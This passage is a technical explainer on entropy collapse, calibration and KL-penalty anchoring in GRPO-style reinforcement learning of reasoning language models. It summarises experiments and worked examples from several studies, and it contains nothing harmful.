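where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the answer's probability and A(a) is its advantage. With η = 1, the three scores change by 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The table shows the new probabilities, and what they would be if the second answer were the right one.

| | Before the step | After, if the first answer is right | After, if the second answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
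| First answer | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.518 |
| Second answer | 0.300 | 0.226 | 0.382 |
| Third answer | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.898 | 0.803 | 0.939 |

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give an approximate formula for the change in entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a) A(a))

The covariance is positive when likely answers tend to have high advantages. If the first answer is right, the covariance is 0.081, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.081 nats. It actually falls by 0.095 nats. If the second answer is right, the covariance is −0.057, and entropy rises by 0.041 nats. The formula becomes more accurate as the steps get smaller.

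Reinforcing an unlikely correct answer therefore raises entropy at first. Further training steps make that answer the most likely one, and entropy then falls toward zero. Usually, the answer the model rates most likely is already more likely to be correct than the alternatives. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training.

The same process also narrows the wording of right answers, although the checker rewards every wording equally. Suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Canberra" has 0.1, and wrong answers share the rest. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.4, but their scores rise by 0.20 and 0.04, because the model samples the first one more often. In one step, the ratio of their probabilities grows from 5 to 5.9. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states that, without entropy regularisation, any optimal model puts all its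 probability on a single right response. That is too strong if every right response earns the same reward, since a model that divides its probability among several of them earns just as much, and the narrowing then comes from the training updates.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin and colleagues, attributes the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. Training raises the probability of such a token and lowers the others, which concentrates the distribution because most sampled tokens are already likely. A negative advantage moves probability from a likely token to the rest. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when the researchers trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.884 nats when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall more narrowly to tokens in right answers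 that the model already predicts with high probability. In its experiments, leaving those tokens out made entropy rise.

Low entropy can eventually stop learning. As samples become more alike, more of GRPO's groups contain only correct or only incorrect answers, and these groups provide no training signal. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book based on small-scale runs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Its samples converged and it stopped improving, although the run did not crash.

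### A fitted curve between entropy and score

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used neither an entropy term nor a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For each model and task, one curve fitted the relation between token entropy H and the validation score:

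score = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, the score would be 0.37 at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 0.48 at 0.1 nats, and 0.50 at zero, where it reaches its maximum of b − a.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, then used it to predict scores over the next 200 steps of the same runs. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve was the same for three training algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME. They concluded that the model gains reward by losing entropy.

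A close fit does not show that the fall in entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both change quickly early in training and then level off, so a smooth curve with two constants can fit the relationship between them even if a third factor causes both changes. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to training without entropy control, and note that studies with other models or training data found different patterns.

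Later runs suggest that the accuracy ceiling isn't fixed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either eight small updates or one large update per batch of responses. Entropy fell to near zero in both runs, but average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 45.5% with eight updates and 50.1% with one. The single-update run also used a higher learning rate, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference.

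Tests of the covariance formula have also had mixed results. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the rate of entropy loss rose and fell together. Jin and colleagues found only weak step-to-step correlations between the two in five training set-ups. They suggest the optimiser is responsible. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with AdamW, which rescales each update using past gradients. The formula explains why entropy tends to fall, but developers can't rely on it to predict how entropy will change at the next step.

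Cui and colleagues also interpret a high covariance early in training as a sign that the model is well calibrated. High covariance is closer to a sign of high AUROC, because it depends on whether more likely answers earn more reward.

### Overconfidence in four GRPO runs

Jin and colleagues tested most directly whether low entropy harms calibration in RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, with 16 sampled responses per problem and no KL penalty. Four runs differed only in the entropy bonus α.

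| Entropy bonus α | −0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weight λ | 0.001 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Token entropy | Most severe collapse | Collapse | Milder fall | Keeps rising late in training |
| Overconfidence | Highest | Second highest | Third highest | Lowest |

The researchers measured confidence as the average log probability per token, separately for right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Lowering entropy with a negative bonus strengthened both effects, and the positive bonuses weakened them. The runs with more entropy collapse were therefore also more overconfident.

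This is limited evidence about calibration, because Jin and colleagues did not report ECE for the test and log probability can't replace it. The negative of the average log probability per token of a model's own responses estimates its token entropy, so runs with lower entropy will show higher log probabilities almost by definition, whether or not their confidence matches their accuracy. Some increase in confidence was also justified, because accuracy rose during training. In their main comparison, GRPO without a bonus raised the average on five mathematics tests from 20% to about 45%.

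The narrower gap between right and wrong responses is more informative, but it has a similar weakness. Log probabilities can't exceed zero, so they get closer together as the model becomes certain. Suppose the average log probability rises from −0.20 to −0.01 for right responses and from −0.30 to −0.02 for wrong ones. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01, but confidence may still rank right responses above wrong ones as often as before. An evaluator could check this by computing AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

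Results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where GRPO again raised both log probabilities and narrowed the gap. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more narrowed the gap further, while training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less left it wider than ordinary GRPO did. The entropy term changes how confident the model is, but its effect on the ECE was not measured in these runs.

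### Whether accuracy requires lower entropy

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve while keeping its entropy. They used adaptive entropy regularisation, a method from the developers of Skywork OR-1, which switches the bonus on only when entropy falls below a target δ. At training step k,

bonus α_k = c_k if H_k < δ, and 0 otherwise

After each step, c rises by a small fixed amount if entropy is below the target, δ, and falls by the same amount otherwise. The researchers set δ to 0.366 nats, the model's initial entropy on 1,000 training prompts, and also tried 0.2. Entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target.

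The table compares these runs with GRPO alone, using 64 samples per question at temperature 1. Pass@64 is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 64. All scores are percentages.

| | Token entropy | AIME 2024 | Five mathematics tests | Pass@64 on those five | Programming and instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 |
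| GRPO alone | 0.018 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 |
| Adaptive bonus, δ = 0.2 | 0.197 | 32.9 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 19.2 |
| Adaptive bonus, δ = 0.366 | 0.309 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

With the higher target, accuracy in mathematics more than doubled while entropy stayed near its starting value. This model's result contradicts the idea that a model can gain accuracy only by losing entropy. It is compatible with the curve from Cui and colleagues, because that curve describes training without intervention.

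However, keeping the entropy improved accuracy only slightly. The lead over GRPO alone was 2.5 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and 0.4 points across all five mathematics tests. The run with a target of 0.2 did worse than both. Outside mathematics, the bonus was associated with lower scores. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model with the higher target solved 6.3% of problems, compared with 12.4% for GRPO alone.

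The researchers then calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that models with higher entropy were always more accurate, and −1 that they were always less accurate.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | −0.49 |
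| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.54 |
| IF-Eval (instruction-following) | 0.63 | −0.83 |

Most of the correlations between entropy and accuracy in mathematics are weak, and the one for IF-Eval changes sign between models. The Llama correlations are rough because they are based on only six trained versions. Lower entropy goes with higher accuracy for both models on LiveCodeBench and Minerva, though the link on Minerva is weak for Qwen. Part of this link may come from sampling at temperature 1, where a model with more entropy makes more random errors. A lower temperature at test time might recover some of the lost accuracy.

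Accuracy can rise whether or not entropy collapses, so a developer can't judge a run by its entropy alone. A collapse may also harm calibration, which is a separate reason to keep some entropy. Measuring the adaptive run's ECE would help test this.

### Setting the bonus

A fixed entropy bonus is the simplest way to counter the fall in entropy, but the right coefficient, α, differs between set-ups. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy over other methods, and 0.01 made it explode. Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 was enough to ease the collapse and 0.002 made entropy climb.

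Response length helps explain why such small numbers matter. Many training programs average both the reward term and the entropy term over tokens, so they in effect maximise

reward + α (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T)

Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens and α is 0.001. Raising the entropy of every token by 1 nat then adds 1 to the objective, as much as a right answer does. With α = 0.01, an increase of 0.1 nats per token adds the same amount. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives the reward more weight, but it shows why an entropy bonus that works for short answers can outweigh the reward when answers are long.

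Verma argues that no fixed bonus is stable, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. A value that balances this pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. Two versions of Verma's search agent failed this way. However, Cui and colleagues had a stable run with a bonus of 0.005, so a fixed bonus can work, though finding the value takes several trial runs.

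With an adaptive entropy bonus, a developer chooses a target entropy instead of searching for a coefficient. The starting model's entropy is a natural target because the developer can measure it before training, but a lower target may give better calibration if the base model is underconfident when it reasons step by step.

The clearest sign that an entropy bonus is too large is entropy that rises above its starting value and keeps rising. When Xu and colleagues used a fixed bonus of 0.01, entropy and response length both surged after about 400 steps. Their best checkpoint still had an average accuracy of 47.8%, compared with 45.5% for GRPO alone, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The bonus was meant to help the model explore, but pass@32 on AIME 2024, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, fell from 59.8% to 50.1%.

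Reward can also take a while to fall after training starts to go wrong. In Verma's experiments with another training method, the number of search steps per task jumped, and the reward fell about 15 training steps later. Verma treats a rise to 1.5 times the normal number of search steps as a warning, but describes this threshold as a rule of thumb from those runs.

Two other ways to slow the loss of entropy are easy to add. One is to raise the temperature at which the model generates training responses, which delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to work reviewed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). The other is a reverse KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its reference.

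### Clipping and the number of updates

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model generated the batch. With the usual limits of 0.2, GRPO stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once this ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below 0.8.

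The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, whereas a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The limit therefore restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens in correct answers, and those increases would raise entropy. For this reason DAPO, a widely used training recipe, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a change called clip-higher. Xu and colleagues checked this explanation by calculating how the updates that clipping blocked would have changed entropy. Those blocked at the upper limit would mostly have raised it, and those blocked at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

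Jin and colleagues compared five settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch.

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Token entropy | Accuracy on five mathematics tests (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| None | None | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

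Only the higher upper clipping limit (clip-higher) prevented collapse, and it pushed entropy above the starting value of 0.366. The method has no target entropy, so entropy can drift. In Cui and colleagues' runs, clip-higher raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. Verma found that it only delayed the collapse. A developer who uses clip-higher still has to monitor entropy for the whole run, since a test of a few hundred steps could end before instability or collapse appears.

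Making fewer updates per batch can also keep entropy higher. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. As the number of updates increased, accuracy on the mathematics tests rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%, while Pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, accuracy was higher with one update (26.0%) than with four (21.4%). Even with one update per batch, entropy fell to near zero in the run by Xu and colleagues.

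The choice of training questions also affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues cut the data from about 17,000 problems to 616 similar ones, entropy fell to 0.024 nats instead of 0.118. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.1% compared with 44.1%, so lower entropy again did not come with lower accuracy.

### Changing the updates for particular tokens

An entropy bonus acts on every token, but a few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues subtracted the mean from each token's log probability and from its advantage, then multiplied the two differences to get a score. The scores averaged 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%. They tried two ways to limit the effect of the high-scoring tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a small random share of the high-scoring tokens out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities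 of the highest-scoring tokens, relative to the version of the model that generated the batch.

On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. On the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. Jin and colleagues did not reproduce the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where GRPO scored 45.0%, Clip-Cov 45.0% and KL-Cov 43.5%. Both methods kept entropy near 0.2 nats, while leaving out the same share of positive-advantage tokens at random kept it at only 0.058 and gave 44.9% accuracy. Choosing tokens by covariance therefore helped to preserve entropy but did not improve accuracy.

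Verma had more success with Clip-Cov than with an entropy bonus or clip-higher alone. With Clip-Cov and an upper clipping limit of 0.28, the search agent's entropy oscillated less and less, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly applies its strongest KL penalty to tokens with low entropy and high covariance.

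Jin and colleagues propose a simpler method based on their finding about positive advantages. It multiplies the loss on every positive-advantage token by a weight w between 0 and 1. In the best-performing version, w starts at 0. After each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is above 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 if entropy is below that. Entropy ended at 0.187 nats, and accuracy on the five mathematics tests was 45.7%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored 21.6%, barely above GRPO with the same four updates per batch and well below GRPO with one update per batch.

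Xu and colleagues balance the updates directly. Their method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy, adds up all the increases (I) and all the decreases (D), and calculates

k = (D − I) / (D + I)

OPEFO then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + k and those that lower it by 1 − k. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, k is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. The average k over a run was only 0.001, so the two effects nearly cancel on most steps, but a small, persistent excess of decreases is enough to deplete the model's entropy. OPEFO scored 52.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% for GRPO with the same single update per batch. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on those same tests, which probably makes these scores too high.

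These studies rank the methods by accuracy, and the differences are often small or specific to one model. They don't show which method best protects calibration. Until someone measures that, a developer has good reason to start with the easiest changes, such as fewer updates per batch or an adaptive bonus, and to compare the trained model's ECE and AUROC with the starting model's.

### Predicting chance outcomes

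GRPO can also cause overconfidence in a way that has little to do with token entropy. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event, such as the result of a biological experiment. The reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true one.

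Their first experiment used a minimal model that chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. GRPO drove every prediction to one of the two extremes. The second used Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The researchers compared GRPO with a version that does not divide by the standard deviation, and with RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by it either.

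| | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Accuracy was almost the same in every case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec attribute it to dividing by the group's standard deviation. They ruled out clipping as the cause because changing the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.001 on the artificial data left GRPO's ECE at 0.239 and the other methods' below 0.01.

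A group of two predictions shows how dividing by the standard deviation leads to overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model samples the predictions 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the reward for 0.8 is 0.13 higher than the reward for 0.7. If it doesn't, the reward for 0.8 is 0.41 lower. The average difference is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.41, or −0.03, so training should favour 0.7. But the division turns the two advantages into 1 and −1, whatever the size of the difference in reward. The prediction of 0.8 then gets an advantage of 1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of 0.4, so training favours it. The same argument favours 0.9 over 0.8, and so on up to 0.99. In larger groups the effect is less extreme but has the same direction, because rewards vary more after the unexpected outcome, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

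The remedy probably won't work on ordinary mathematics problems. When the right answer is fixed, the division multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much a question counts but not which answer training favours. RLOO omits the division, yet Cui and colleagues found that RLOO and GRPO followed the same curve of falling entropy and rising scores.

The experiment also shows that a model can have low entropy without being overconfident. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, the best model always writes 0.7, so its choice of number has zero entropy and its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. The results of Bereket and Leskovec show that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated predictions when the reward depends on the stated probability. A reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer gives the model no such reason to express doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning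 and Confidence* argues that overconfidence is therefore built into RLVR, and that updates for accuracy conflict with updates for calibration.

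## Anchoring the model to a frozen reference

A reverse KL penalty can help preserve the uncertainty a model had before training, because it discourages the model from moving away from the reference's probabilities. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *CARE-RFT* that such a penalty prevented most of the rise in calibration error during RLVR, but reduced the gain in mathematics by up to about half.

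### Choosing the reference

The penalty pulls the model toward the reference's confidence whether or not that confidence matches the reference's accuracy. Suppose the reference has an average confidence of 0.85 on a set of problems and gets 65% of them right. If the penalty keeps the trained model's average confidence within 0.05 of that, the model will be overconfident by at least 15 percentage points unless its accuracy rises.

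The trained model can be miscalibrated even if the reference is calibrated, because training also changes accuracy. Suppose a reference is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.60, and training raises accuracy to 75% by reordering answers that were nearly tied. If the penalty holds confidence at 0.65, the trained model is underconfident by 10 points. The penalty therefore preserves calibration best where the reference is calibrated and training isn't expected to change accuracy, as with factual questions during training on mathematics.

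Most developers use the model from the start of reinforcement learning as the reference. If that model is already overconfident, they could anchor to an earlier, better calibrated one, but the penalty would then work against everything the model has learned since. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued a run from its best checkpoint with the base model as the reference. Performance deteriorated rapidly, so they used the best checkpoint as the reference instead.

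### Estimating the penalty from samples

The exact reverse KL for complete responses is a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the tokens that the model samples. For each sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators:

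K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 and K3 both average to the reverse KL, because r averages to 1 over the model's own samples. For example, if the model is the three-city reference, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sharpened to T = 0.5, K1 is 0.27 for "Canberra", −0.43 for "Sydney" and −1.53 for "Melbourne". K3 is 0.03, 0.11 and 2.07 for the same cities. Weighted by the sharpened model's probabilities, both average 0.091 nats, but K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy.

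An estimator can give the correct penalty on average and still train the model in the wrong direction. The model's weights affect the average penalty by setting the penalty on each sampled token and by determining how often the model samples that token. The gradient includes only the first effect if the penalty is in the loss, and only the second if the program subtracts the penalty from the reward.

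The table applies the formulas from Shah and colleagues to the sharpened model. It shows how one step on the penalty alone, with a learning rate of 1, would change each token's score on average.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.137 | +0.101 | +0.035 | Lowers reverse KL |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| K3 in the loss | −0.183 | +0.104 | +0.078 | Lowers forward KL |
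| K3 in the reward | +0.046 | −0.003 | −0.043 | Away from the reference |

The sharpened model gives "Canberra" more probability than the reference does, so a working penalty should lower its score and raise the others. K1 in the reward does this with the correct gradient. K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the loss, the version GRPO made popular, follows the gradient of the forward KL at each token, although the text before that token comes from the trained model. K3 in the reward follows the gradient of the reverse KL minus the forward KL, so it can push the model to drop tokens the reference would use.

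Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Every run with K3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely. With K1 in the loss, some runs resembled training without a penalty and others became unstable. The other two versions were stable, but the models' accuracy fell as β rose.

At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss. The relative improvement averaged 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on three college science tests for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In a separate experiment at β = 0.1, adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss, which also restores the correct gradient, outperformed K3 in the loss too.

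K3 in the loss may still preserve more variety, because in the Qwen runs it kept forward KL lower and entropy higher than K1 in the reward did. The experiments measured accuracy but not calibration, so they don't show which version protects it better. The same β can have very different effects depending on the estimator and where it is placed, so a developer comparing values of β should keep both fixed.

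In large runs, an older copy of the model often generates the training responses, and none of the four versions then has an exactly correct gradient. Even so, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised such runs at β = 0.005, while runs without a penalty became unstable.

### Calibration with and without an anchor

Li and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH training set for 700 steps. They used GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that clips updates by the probability of the whole response. They ran each algorithm without an anchor, with a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.04, and with a modified "skewed" penalty at the same β.

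They scored MATH by Pass@4. To measure calibration, they drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA multiple-choice question at a temperature of 0.7 and took the share that chose the most common option as the model's confidence. Before training, the 3B model scored 0.410 on MATH with an ECE of 0.102, and the 7B model scored 0.498 with an ECE of 0.089.

| | MATH, no anchor | MATH, reverse KL | MATH, skewed | ECE, no anchor | ECE, reverse KL | ECE, skewed |
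|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 0.610 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.660 | 0.570 | 0.642 | 0.240 | 0.129 | 0.134 |
| 3B, GSPO | 0.701 | 0.590 | 0.693 | 0.260 | 0.131 | 0.139 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.724 | 0.602 | 0.699 | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.761 | 0.641 | 0.740 | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 7B, GSPO | 0.798 | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.149 | 0.088 | 0.101 |

In all six comparisons, ECE rose without an anchor, by between 0.056 and 0.158. Reverse KL kept ECE within 0.03 of the base model's, but it reduced the gain on MATH to between 46% and 64% of the gain without an anchor. The skewed penalty kept most of the gain with a similar ECE.

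The anchor also protected factual knowledge. With GRPO on the 3B model, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 0.489 to 0.350 without an anchor, but only to 0.480 with reverse KL and 0.465 with the skewed penalty. On SelfAware, a set of questions with no known answer, the base model declined to answer 37% of the time. This fell to 25% without an anchor and to about 35% with either penalty.

Li and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to entropy collapse. Token entropy fell to near zero in the unanchored GRPO run, levelled off much higher under reverse KL, and settled in between under the skewed penalty. But judging by their figures, lost accuracy seems to matter at least as much. If the most common answer is right about as often as the single answer scored for accuracy, average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.350 + 0.210 = 0.56 for the unanchored 3B model. That model was therefore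 far from giving the same option every time. By the same calculation, the base model's average confidence was between 0.39 and 0.59, so training may not have raised confidence on these questions at all. The 14-point fall in accuracy is large enough to explain the whole rise in ECE.

These results have several limitations. Li and colleagues measured ECE only on TruthfulQA, and calibration may change differently on mathematics, where accuracy rose. Pass@4 favours models with varied answers, so the anchor could reduce single-answer accuracy more than the table suggests. Ten samples also measure confidence only coarsely. If a model is evenly split between two options, the more common one gets 62% of ten samples on average, rather than 50%. The models are also small. The tables give no error ranges, so differences of about 0.01 in ECE may be noise.

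### Training on right or wrong answers alone

To find where the damage comes from, Li and colleagues ran GRPO on the 3B model with only the right answers, then with only the wrong ones.

| | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.102 |
| Right answers only, no anchor | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.190 |
| Right answers only, reverse KL | 0.45 | 0.470 | 0.142 |
| Wrong answers only, no anchor | 0.29 | 0.310 | 0.242 |
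| Wrong answers only, reverse KL | 0.40 | 0.420 | 0.171 |
| Both, no anchor | 0.61 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| Both, reverse KL | 0.51 | 0.480 | 0.125 |

Training on right answers made the model overconfident. Li and colleagues argue that the reward reinforces every token of a successful solution, including faulty steps that happened to lead to the right answer. Training on wrong answers did more harm and left the model with low confidence even in its right answers. This training lowers the probability of every token in a failed solution, including the sound steps and ordinary grammar.

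The second result suggests that entropy is not a reliable measure of calibration. Jin and colleagues found that training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less kept entropy high, but similar training here produced the largest ECE of any run on the 3B model except GSPO without an anchor. The reverse KL penalty reduced ECE whether the model trained on right answers or wrong ones.

### A penalty with a ceiling

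A token that the reference considers nearly impossible may begin a better solution, but ordinary reverse KL makes it very costly to use. The skewed version compares the model with a mixture of itself and the reference:

mixture = α model + (1 − α) ref

skewed penalty = KL(model || mixture)

The mixture's probability for any token is at least α times the model's. The ratio of the model's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most 1/α, and the penalty at each token position is at most log(1/α). The main experiments use α = 0.8, which limits the penalty to log 1.25, or about 0.22 nats, per position.

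The gradient has the same ceiling. Let u be a token's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference. Under ordinary reverse KL, the cost of raising the token's probability slightly is log u + 1, which grows without limit. Under the skewed penalty it is

C(u) = log[u / (αu + 1 − α)] + 1 − αu / (αu + 1 − α)

As u grows, the fraction in the logarithm approaches 1/α and the last fraction approaches 1, so C(u) approaches log(1/α). Its slope is

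(1 − α)² / [u(αu + 1 − α)²]

The slope is always positive, so C(u) rises toward the ceiling and never passes it. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.5, the penalty is 7.2 under ordinary reverse KL and 0.22 under the skewed version.

The skewed penalty is also much weaker for small changes, which complicates the comparison. Near the reference, where u is close to 1, its slope is (1 − α)² instead of 1. At α = 0.8 that is 0.04, so a skewed penalty with β = 0.04 acts on small changes like an ordinary reverse KL penalty with β = 0.0016. The table adds this equivalent β to Li and colleagues' results for GRPO on the 3B model at four values of α.

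| α | Equivalent β for small changes | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary reverse KL) | 0.04 | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.0144 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.128 |
| 0.8 | 0.0016 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.132 |
| 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.592 | 0.458 | 0.138 |

The gain on MATH could come from the ceiling, from the weaker penalty or from both. Li and colleagues used β = 0.04 for all their anchored runs, so they did not test ordinary reverse KL at a smaller β. If reverse KL at β = 0.0016 gave a similar MATH score and ECE, a developer could get the same benefit without changing the form of the penalty.

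### Variety lost behind a small penalty

A model can lose variety even when its reverse KL from the reference is low. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at step 140. After that, reward on the training problems kept rising while AIME accuracy fell. They then restarted training from the step-140 checkpoint, using it as the reference, and tried β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The three smaller values only delayed the decline. The largest prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

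After 100 further steps, reverse KL was much lower with a larger β, but forward KL fell much more slowly as β increased and stayed disproportionately high. The trained models seldom produced text that was unlikely under the reference, but they had stopped producing much of what the reference would produce.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the penalty, since reverse KL penalizes a dropped answer only slightly. That explanation is incomplete, because their main runs used K3 in the loss, which on average follows the forward KL at each token. Sampling probably accounts for some of the rest. If the model's probability for "Melbourne" has dropped from 0.1 to 0.001, the token appears about once in a thousand draws, with r = 100. The gradient is correct on average, but most batches don't include the token, so they give no sign that its probability has dropped. The model can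 lose a whole method of solving a problem in the same way.

Their remedy, ARMOR, puts the missing answers back into the training data. For each question, it samples up to four answers from the reference and adds a correct one to the 15 or so that the current model generates. It also replaces the model's probability in the clipping ratio with a mixture of the model and the reference, which allows larger updates to tokens that are likely under the reference. Average accuracy on three mathematics contests rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base, with about 25% more sampling. Runs that used only the mixture improved at first and then declined, so the reference's answers were necessary for stability. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the three contests, which biases the reported gains upward.

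A fixed reference also can't preserve what the model learns later. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared penalties of β = 0.001 and β = 0.01 with replay, which trains the model again on its own earlier successes. In mathematics, neither penalty matched replay's final Pass@1 or Pass@64. In programming, where the starting model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited improvement.

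### The case for no anchor

Many developers of reasoning models have decided against using the penalty. Lu, Huang and colleagues (*PrAg-PO*, 2026) note that DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all remove it, on the grounds that it keeps the model too close to its reference to reason well. Removing it also saves the memory and computation that the reference requires. Shah and colleagues got the best results without the penalty in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs.

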